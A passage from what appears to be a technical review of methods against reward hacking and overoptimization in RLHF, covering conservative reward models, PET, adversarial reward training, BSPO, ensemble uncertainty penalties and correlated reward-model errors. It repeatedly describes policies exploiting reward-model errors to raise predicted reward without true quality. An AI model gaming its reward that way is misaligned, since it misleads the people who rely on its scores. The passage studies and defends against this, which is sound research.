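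The SFT policy was also a weak baseline. It had trained on Wikipedia's sentences about thousands of people whom Llama 2 7B knew little about, and Kang and colleagues themselves say such training teaches a model to invent facts. They didn't test simpler remedies, such as fine-tuning the model on its own answers after removing the false claims. The comparison between the two reward models is better evidence for the method, because both policies started from the same SFT model. On biographies, it shows a gain of 11 points, smaller than the 17-point gain over SFT alone.

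### Newer models and longer answers

The biography and plot experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and no published study has repeated them on a newer model or with longer answers. In 2025, Kang and colleagues added results for Mistral 7B, but only for trivia questions. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly because Amatya and colleagues retrained five other factuality methods and did not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. It would also be affordable, because the original experiments needed little computing.

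The closest extension comes from Li and colleagues, who trained reward models on a pretrained model's own checked claims, much as Kang and colleagues did. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 14B with such a reward model as the only source of factual reward, and its FActScore on 500 biographies rose from 46.8% to 69.6%. That is somewhat more than the rise from 47% to 64% with Llama 2 7B, although the two studies used different judges and starting points. The answers were also much longer than a sentence. On a separate set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, they still contained about 12 supported claims each after the large drop in recall.

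This suggests the recipe can raise precision in newer models and longer answers, but it has some of the same weaknesses. The same language model, using the same copy of Wikipedia, labeled the reward model's training claims and judged the biographies. When Li and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4.1, compare answers for factuality and completeness, it chose the trained policy's answers over the original model's only 37% of the time on one benchmark and 15% on another.

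Li and colleagues also had no standard reward model for comparison, so the evidence that training with a conservative one produces a better policy still comes from Llama 2 7B's one-sentence answers.

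## Training objectives that push rewards down

Kang and colleagues' method leaves no margin of safety once the policy starts to favor claims that the reward model overrates. Developers can add one by changing the reward model's loss. During training, they search for inputs that an optimizer would choose and penalize the reward model for scoring them highly. This is a form of pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate of value when the data leave the value uncertain.

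### Conservative Q-learning

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try new actions. For example, a robot might learn from logs of another controller's movements. The agent estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it expects after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and favors actions with high estimates. If it overrates an action that is missing from the record, it can't discover the mistake by trying the action, just as nothing corrects a fixed reward model that scores a claim about Eric Hacker too highly.

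Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The squared error fits the data $D$. Its target $T(s,a)$ is the reward that followed the action plus the current estimate of later rewards. The average over $\mu$ lowers the values of actions the agent would choose, and the average over $D$ raises the values of logged actions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of both changes. As the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the squared error keeps the values of well-documented actions close to their targets, so the penalty mostly lowers high values supported by little data.

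The effect is easiest to see when there is only one step, as when a language model writes one answer and receives one reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a)=\bar r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_D(a)}-1\right),$$

where $\bar r(a)$ is the average reward recorded for action $a$ and $\pi_D(a)$ is its share of the data. The value falls if the agent chooses the action more often than the data contain it, and rises if the agent chooses it less often. Suppose 90% of the data show action A and 10% show B, while the agent chooses B 90% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value of B falls by 0.8 and the value of A rises by 0.09. The agent's average value is then 0.71 too low.

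Action A's value is now slightly too high. Kumar and colleagues accept this because they want a lower bound on the average value of the agent's actions, not on each action's value. Without the term that raises the values of actions in the data, every value would be a lower bound, but the average would be 0.81 too low. They proved that each version gives its lower bound if $\alpha$ is large enough to cover sampling error, and that the necessary $\alpha$ shrinks as the data grow.

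The proofs assume that the agent chooses only actions found in the data. If an action is missing from the data, $\pi_D(a)$ is zero, so the formula has no finite answer and the penalty lowers the action's value without limit. Language models usually produce such actions, since a new answer almost never matches a labeled one word for word. A neural network wouldn't behave exactly as the formula describes, because actions share its weights and the data on one action also affect the values of similar ones. How far a new answer's score falls therefore depends on which labeled answers the network represents similarly.

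On simulated robots and video games, conservative Q-learning often earned two to five times the reward of earlier methods. The strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, still needs some tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a usual range of 1 to 10 for a fixed $\alpha$ and describes a variant that adjusts it automatically.

### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, applied the same idea to design problems, such as finding a protein that glows brightly or a robot body that walks well. Their model predicts a single score for a design, which makes it a closer relative of a reward model than a Q-function is. They trained it on past designs $x$ with measured scores $y$ by minimizing

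$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(f(x)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ is a collection of designs whose predicted scores are probably too high. To find them, the researchers start from a design in the data and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. Training then lowers the predicted scores of the resulting designs, and the search finds new ones as the model changes.

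If $\alpha$ is too small, the model still overrates bad designs, but if it is too large, the model scores every design outside the data below those inside it, and the search never finds anything new. Instead of choosing $\alpha$ directly, Trabucco and colleagues limited how far the average score of the designs found by the search may exceed the average score of the data, and let $\alpha$ adjust until the model met that limit.

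The method did best, or within one standard deviation of best, on four of seven tasks. Its normalized average score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for the same kind of search on one ordinary model and 0.852 for the next best method, which averaged several ordinary models. In one task, designing a four-legged robot, the search on an ordinary model ended with a design that scored 0.293, although the data contained one that scored 0.565. For short DNA sequences, however, the ordinary model led to slightly better designs than the conservative one.

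The lower bound on the scores holds only for designs that the search can reach in the number of steps used during training, so Trabucco and colleagues also stopped the final search after 50 steps. Reinforcement learning on a language model has no such natural stopping point, so it can run for thousands of updates and reach text that no search found while the reward model was being trained.

### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

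Text can't change in tiny steps the way a robot's leg length can, so a reward model needs another way to find overrated inputs. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, used best-of-$n$ sampling: a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model that has learned from human comparisons. It then solves

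$$\min_r\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big(V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\lambda\,L_D(r).$$

$V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to the answers of policy $\pi$, and $L_D(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons. The policy is trained to maximize $V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, its lead over a fixed SFT model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the reward model is trained to keep both that lead and $L_D(r)$ small. The objective uses the lead because human comparisons determine only differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every answer's score would not change how well $r$ predicts them.

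Such contests are often unstable, since the policy has to keep learning against a reward model that keeps changing. Best-of-$n$ sampling removes this problem. Among all the policies that pick one of $n$ samples, none can score higher on a reward model than the policy that picks by that reward model's own scores. The inner maximization therefore needs no training. Each round of PET has three steps:

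1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 answers from the SFT model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw one more answer from the SFT model as the reference.
3. Update the reward model to lower the score of the winning answer, raise the score of the reference answer and keep predicting the human comparisons.

The weight $\lambda$, which Xu and colleagues set to 10, keeps the reward model from becoming too pessimistic. Suppose the winning answers all have a certain style that the reference answers lack. If labelers preferred this style in a share $p$ of the comparisons that test it, and those comparisons make up a share $f$ of the data, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a preference of

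$$p-\frac{1}{\lambda f}.$$

This assumes that best-of-$n$ still selects the style at that score. If all the comparisons test the style and labelers preferred it 70% of the time, the prediction falls slightly, to 60%. If only one comparison in twenty tests it, the formula gives a negative number, which is impossible for a prediction. The score then falls until best-of-$n$ selects another kind of answer. PET therefore lowers scores most for styles that score highly on little evidence.

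Xu and colleagues also proved that the policy PET selects does almost as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover, and that the possible shortfall halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. Roughly, the data cover a policy if a reward model that predicts the comparisons well can't be badly wrong about that policy's answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that with pessimism, the data only have to cover one good policy instead of every policy that training might consider. Without pessimism, training could select a policy that the data don't cover because its reward was overestimated.

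The guarantee assumes that the set of possible reward models includes the true reward. It is also doubtful that the labeled comparisons cover obscure facts. Two reward models could rank the answers in every labeled comparison the same way and still give their highest scores to different claims about which award Hacker won.

### How well the pessimistic reward worked

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a collection of online posts with summaries written by people. Every policy and reward model was a version of Pythia-1b, a language model with one billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether each policy's summary was better than the human one:

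| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy when it used the ordinary reward model but not when it used the pessimistic one. This is strong evidence that PET removed the errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. The result is a little surprising because the pessimistic model was trained only against best-of-64 sampling, and the PPO policy moved much further than that sampling allows. Choosing the best of 64 samples can make an answer at most 64 times as likely, which limits the KL divergence to about 4.2. The guarantee doesn't explain the result, because it covers best-of-$n$ policies and not PPO.

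PET's gain over common practice is small. Developers normally use a KL penalty. PPO with the ordinary reward model and this penalty won 40.2% of the time, compared with 40.8% for PET without the penalty. Averaged over two training runs, the figures were 40.5% and 41.4%. PET's advantage was clearer when the judge compared the two policies' summaries directly and preferred PET's 57.2% of the time. Combining the penalty with the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate to 36.0%, which suggests that using both made training too cautious.

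Other comparisons were similarly mixed. When Xu and colleagues generated summaries using best-of-$n$ sampling without PPO, the pessimistic reward beat the ordinary one by 9.8 points with 16 samples but by 2.6 points with 128. On a task that required policies to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 in one run. Its two-run average was 96.1, which implies a score of about 93.9 in the other run, below the 95.0 of a method that trains no separate reward model.

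In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a stronger adversary, a policy trained to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each as the rejected half of a comparison with an ordinary answer, and retrained the first reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning could then run for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models before reward hacking began, meaning that the policy exploited the reward model's errors to raise its predicted reward without improving the true quality of its answers.

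The flaws Bukharin and colleagues found included high scores for answers without punctuation and for answers with random text in the middle. Their search may miss a false claim about Hacker's awards because it relies on disagreement between two reward models. If neither model has information about those awards, both may give the claim the same high score.

### Limiting the policy instead

A conservative reward model changes the scores without limiting how far the policy can move, while a conservative policy has that limit and uses the original scores. The most common limit is the KL penalty, which applies whether or not the reward model is reliable on the answers the policy moves toward.

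Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried to draw the boundary around the reward model's training data instead. They trained one network both to score answers and to predict the next token of the answers in that data. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), treats a token as supported if this network gives it a nonzero probability $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ after the text so far, $s$. The value estimates that guide the policy then follow the rule

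$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \pi_D(a\mid s)>0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Training therefore steers the policy away from unsupported tokens. In theory, it doesn't change the relative value of answers made only of supported ones. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs a cutoff.

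To check that the boundary was meaningful, Dai and colleagues compared each answer that policies had written during reinforcement learning with one from the initial model. Following Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. The smaller reward model picked the same winner as the gold model 75.9% of the time when the answers had only supported tokens and 58.1% of the time when they had unsupported ones, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

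They then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with reward models of three sizes. With most other methods, the gold score eventually fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, but with BSPO both kept rising. BSPO also let the policy move further from the initial model than was safe with any KL penalty they tried, which supports the argument that distance from the initial model poorly predicts where a reward model is reliable.

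BSPO would probably do little about plausible false claims. After "he was named the International League's", both "Pitcher of the Year" and "Pitcher of the Week" are ordinary continuations, and BSPO would count both as supported if the training data contain enough baseball biographies. The KL penalty has the same weakness, because staying close to the SFT model does not prevent false claims if that model already invents facts. Both methods limit the policy and so tend to preserve such habits, whereas a conservative reward can lead the policy away from them.

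Dai and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer. Their experiments used a gold model in place of human judges, and its scores are more consistent than human ratings would be.

### Does a cautious starting policy make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a conservative policy can increase reward hacking later. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They used different values of $\beta$, the setting that determines how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to its reference model. They then trained each policy further by reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems. The reward was the average score of three smaller reward models, and they measured true quality by the share of correct answers.

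At each step, they scaled the predicted and true measures by their starting values and subtracted the true one from the predicted one. They defined hacking damage as the sum of the positive gaps over training. The damage was 31.1 with $\beta=0.31$, 43.0 with $\beta=1.00$ and 145.8 with $\beta=2.38$. Their explanation is that a more conservative policy writes less varied answers, on which the reward models disagree more, and that training exploits this disagreement.

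The evidence for this is weak. With only three settings, the damage would rise in perfect order one time in six by chance. All three policies also had nearly the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), which measures how spread out a policy's choices are. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of the most conservative policy rose slightly instead of collapsing.

The theory doesn't help. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy can't rise as $\beta$ increases, but both their proof sketch and the longer derivation conclude that it can't fall. DPO's ideal policy shows why their statement is doubtful. It is proportional to

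$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so a larger $\beta$ weakens the pull toward high-reward answers and brings the policy closer to the reference model. If the reference model's answers are varied, the policy's answers should be too.

The damage measure also has problems. For most of training the gap was negative, meaning the predicted reward rose less than true performance, which is the opposite of reward hacking. With the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached −3 million, probably because the starting value used for scaling was close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues also used $\beta$ to set the penalty strength during reinforcement learning, so the three runs differed in more than their starting policies.

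A cautious starting policy could still cause problems, since it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. But this experiment doesn't establish that such a policy causes problems. The experiment also provides little evidence about conservative reward models, because all three of its reward models were ordinary.

### What a penalty would do to unfamiliar claims

None of these studies measured the factual accuracy of long answers. The summarization test is the closest, but a reward model that scores a summary is also given the original post, while one that scores a biography is given no source to compare it with.

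The one-step formula for conservative Q-learning gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose developers add the same penalty to a reward model that judges single claims, applying it to the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, that a claim is true. For a group of claims that the model can't tell apart, the best prediction becomes

$$q=\frac{k}{n}-\alpha\left(\frac{m}{d}-1\right).$$

As before, $k/n$ is the share of the group's $n$ labeled claims that are true. The group makes up a share $d$ of all labeled claims and a share $m$ of the policy's claims.

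A standard reward model might give unfamiliar claims a default of 0.8. If the policy makes such claims as often as they appear in the labeled data, $m/d$ is 1 and the default stays at 0.8. The penalty applies only when the policy makes them more often. If their share doubles, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 lowers the default to 0.5, below the 0.6 needed for a claim to raise the expected reward under Kang and colleagues' scoring. PET would probably behave similarly, because it compares the winning answer with one from the SFT model, and that answer may contain as many invented claims. Such a penalty could stop reinforcement learning from encouraging more guesses, but it wouldn't remove the guesses the policy was already making.

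Kang and colleagues' choice of training data does address those guesses, so the two methods might combine well. But the term that raises scores in the data could then make guessing worthwhile again. Suppose a conservative reward model has a default of 0.3, and the policy learns to make unfamiliar claims half as often as the labeled data contain them. With $\alpha=0.3$ the default rises to 0.45, which is harmless. With $\alpha=1$ it rises to 0.8, which is high enough to encourage guessing. Developers could avoid this by raising the scores only of claims that the fact-checker accepted, or by leaving out the term and accepting lower scores for familiar true claims as well.

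## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) and similar methods change the reward model itself. Developers can also leave the reward model as it is, estimate how uncertain each score is, and subtract a penalty from the uncertain ones. The policy then trains on

$$r_{\text{low}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,u(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is its estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This is a lower confidence bound: if $u$ is accurate and $\lambda$ is large enough, the true reward will rarely be lower.

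Under this rule, a claim about Eric Hacker's pitching should keep most of its score, while a guess about his awards should lose much of its score. This requires $u$ to be large for the guess. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate $u$, and none of the studies behind them tested the estimate on claims about obscure people.

### Combining several reward models

The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models, and measure how much their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

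$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The mean isn't really conservative, because one member's very high score can raise it. The minimum doesn't overrate an answer as long as at least one member doesn't, but a single member that scores too low can give a good answer a low score. The variance penalty lowers the score more when the members disagree more.

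Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' setup, with a large "gold" reward model as the judge. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

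They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance didn't. Under PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

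Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but by only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. Disagreement therefore marks some of the errors that reinforcement learning exploits.

Reward models trained on comparisons need their scores adjusted to a common level before the minimum or variance across an ensemble is meaningful. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, so one member might score every answer to a prompt much higher than another does. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) added a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. Reward models trained on true and false labels, such as Kang and colleagues', don't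 have this problem.

### A formula that joins the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward for an answer as a random quantity with distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, but pays a cost proportional to the KL divergence between them:

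$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling, which favors low scores. When $\beta$ is large, moving away from $p$ costs so much that $\tilde r$ stays close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies to

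$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

Suppose ten reward models judge a claim about Hacker's awards under Kang and colleagues' scoring. Eight are certain that it is true and score it 2, while two are certain that it is false and score it −3. The mean is 1, the minimum is −3 and the variance is 4. The formula and its normal approximation give:

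| $\beta$ | Exact value | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 |

At $\beta=1$, the approximation isn't pessimistic enough, because it doesn't account for how far the two low scores lie below the rest. At $\beta=0.25$, it is far too pessimistic. It gives −7, but no reweighting of the ten scores could produce that, since none of them is below −3. In the exact calculation, the adversary puts almost all the probability on the two low scores, which brings the average close to −3. The penalty for this reweighting adds $0.25\times\log 5$, or about 0.40, so the result is −2.60.

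Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. With five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. For true-or-false claims, however, the exact formula seems safer, because the scores of confident reward models cluster at two values and are far from normally distributed.

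Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the KL penalty coefficient, so that developers have one less number to tune. But the KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves, while $\beta$ in this formula reflects how much developers distrust the reward model, and they acknowledge that the best values may differ. Their work is purely theoretical, so nobody knows yet how well the suggestion works.

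The choice matters a great deal for long answers. With the mean, including a claim raises the reward if more than 60% of the members rate it as certainly true. With the exact formula at $\beta=1$, the threshold is 95.7%, so including the claim lowers the reward if even one member in ten rates it as false.

### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with one reward model and a small additional network, the predictor. They adapted a technique that encourages agents to explore by rewarding them for reaching situations where a network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error where that technique adds it. They proceeded as follows:

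1. They sampled answers from a language model to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.
2. They ran each answer through the reward model and recorded the features $T(x,y)$ at one of its inner layers.
3. They trained the predictor $P$ to reproduce those features from the same text.
4. To score a new answer, they subtracted $\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$ from its reward.

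The predictor was trained only on typical answers, so a large error suggests that an answer is unusual. This training requires prompts but no labels, and scoring an answer takes about as much compute as running the reward model again.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on best-of-$n$ sampling with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. The predictor had trained only on GSM8K. With 512 samples per question, the chosen answers were right this often:

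| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by nearly ten points. Much of this gain comes from avoiding the drop in accuracy caused by drawing too many samples. When each method used its best number of samples, the reward model alone reached 79.3% and the reward model with the penalty reached 82.6%, a difference of about three points.

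The BigBench-Hard results are better evidence about the reward model than about the penalty. If the reward model's scores had contained no information, choosing by them would have been the same as choosing at random, and accuracy wouldn't have depended on the number of samples. But accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% as the number of samples grew. The highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers, so adding the scores to the penalty gave half the accuracy of using the penalty alone. Developers would do better to discard such a reward model on these tasks than to correct it, but they would need some labeled answers to find that out.

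The penalty may work partly because it favors correctly formatted answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. An answer that looks like a typical GSM8K solution is at least likely to state its result in the required format.

The predictor also has to be accurate, but too much accuracy makes it less useful. Larger predictors reproduced the features about twice as accurately as small ones, yet led to slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K with many samples (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for small predictors). Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its errors no longer identify them.

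For factual claims, the penalty has the same weakness as BSPO and the KL penalty, since a false claim can be ordinary text. If a language model regularly invents awards for obscure pitchers, the predictor will learn to reproduce the features of those claims. The penalty would be more useful against strange text that a policy starts producing late in training, but Yu and colleagues used it only to choose among finished answers. A policy trained against it for thousands of steps might learn to exploit the predictor's errors too.

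Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a representation $z$. Training pushes $z$ to keep whatever predicts labelers' preferences and to discard the rest, a method known as an information bottleneck. They found that answers produced by reward hacking lay far from the SFT model's answers, as measured by

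$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $z$ over the SFT model's answers. They subtract a penalty for this distance during reinforcement learning. They also use it as an alarm, by tracking the share of answers that are further out than about 99% of the SFT model's answers should be. If that share climbs, developers can stop training.

Miao and colleagues observed the pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, but it may not extend to facts that the SFT model already makes up, since these would lie near the center of its distribution. The compression could even make the problem worse, because if labelers couldn't tell which award Hacker won, the award wouldn't predict their preferences, and training would push InfoRM to discard it.

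### Reward models that are wrong together

An ensemble can reveal an error only if some of its members don't make it, which makes errors on unfamiliar claims hard to detect. A reward model's default prediction for these claims depends on the labels of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. The members of an ensemble usually share those labels, as well as the pretrained model that determines which examples are unfamiliar.

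Reward models that share a default score agree most closely on the claims they have the least information about. Suppose ten models share a default of 0.8 while only 30% of the policy's guesses are true. Each model then gives +1 to a guess worth −1.5. The mean and the minimum are both +1 and the variance is zero, so none of the three rules lowers the score.

Nobody has tested this prediction on unfamiliar claims, but there is plenty of evidence that reward models share errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles from a single pretrained model to judge summaries, and measured their error against a reward model trained on the full dataset. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Labeling the comparisons on which the members disagreed most was also no better than labeling random ones.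 Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, but didn't train an ensemble from several pretrained models to check.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times per task. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the researchers used one to select the highest-scoring of many answers, models from the same pretraining run gave that answer a higher score than models from other runs did, because models from the same run shared mistakes.

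Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. In one summarization test with the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble beat the SFT model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. But some errors remained even with separate pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average score of five separately pretrained models, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. In a similar experiment, summaries doubled in length. The labelers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all five reward models led the policy to exaggerate this preference.

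In the one task that concerned facts, the policy had to summarize news articles without contradicting them. Ensembles helped only slightly, and separate pretraining made little difference. All the reward models led policies to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model encourages saying less because it is such an easy way to avoid errors. The reward models had the article as input, so this task doesn't test claims they can't check.

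Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of shared errors. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{error variance of the mean}=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

As the correlation rises, the mean becomes less reliable and the disagreement shrinks. With ten models and a correlation of 0.9, the mean still has 91% of a single model's error variance, while the disagreement reflects only 9% of it. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify an error that all the models share. If every model's error rises by some amount and the answer's true quality falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. Only outside evidence, such as fact-checked labels,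 can distinguish the two cases.

Averaging reward models helps less when their errors are correlated, as the earlier example of 100 possible details for Hacker's biography shows. Each detail was worth −1.5, but random errors with a standard deviation of 1 made the best-looking one seem worth about +1.0. Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45. The best-looking detail then seems worth about −0.4, and the policy leaves it out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it still seems worth about +0.4. Above a correlation of roughly 0.36, the best-looking detail would seem worth including however many reward models were averaged.

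Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This correlation may be an overestimate, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four models.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that training against an ensemble with a shared bias leads toward the policy that is best under the biased average reward, no matter how well the members' independent errors cancel.

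Shared errors may also explain why the choice of rule often matters little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually performed best or nearly best. When Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to math problems, no rule clearly chose better answers than the mean, though the test was small and the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right. Conservative rules seem to help most when the individual reward models are noisy, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels.

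### Making the members differ

Pretraining several large models from scratch is too expensive for most developers, so it matters how much models still disagree when they share part of their training. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured this for models that predict text. Models that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than models trained entirely separately. Models that split later and trained only small LoRA corrections disagreed a quarter to half as much as models that split at the same point and trained all their weights. Kang and colleagues used LoRA, so the models in an ensemble built their way would probably disagree little.

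Rewarding disagreement during training didn't solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried it, the ensemble members predicted text less accurately, which canceled most of the benefit. They are more optimistic about larger models, because disagreement shrinks with scale more slowly than the error the members share. Disagreement among larger models therefore reflects a larger share of their total error. It is an open question whether this holds for reward models.

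Ensembles that take less compute to train can still work well in standard tests. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three output layers. Policies trained with either reached similar gold scores, although the single model needed one pass through the training data instead of three. Its three outputs share nearly all their weights, so much of the benefit in such tests may come from averaging out noise in the last layer. Averaging wouldn't change a default that all three outputs learned from the same labels.

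Other methods estimate uncertainty without relying on disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles with several alternatives, including one that keeps a single reward model and calculates

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}.$$

Here $z$ contains the features of the answer, and $H$ summarizes how the features varied in the training comparisons. The uncertainty $u$ is large if $z$ points in a direction that the training data rarely covered. This could flag an unfamiliar claim even if every member of an ensemble agreed on it. But Kang and colleagues' image classifiers produced features of smaller magnitude for unfamiliar inputs, and halving $z$ also halves $u$. If reward models behave the same way, $u$ could decrease for unfamiliar answers instead of increasing.

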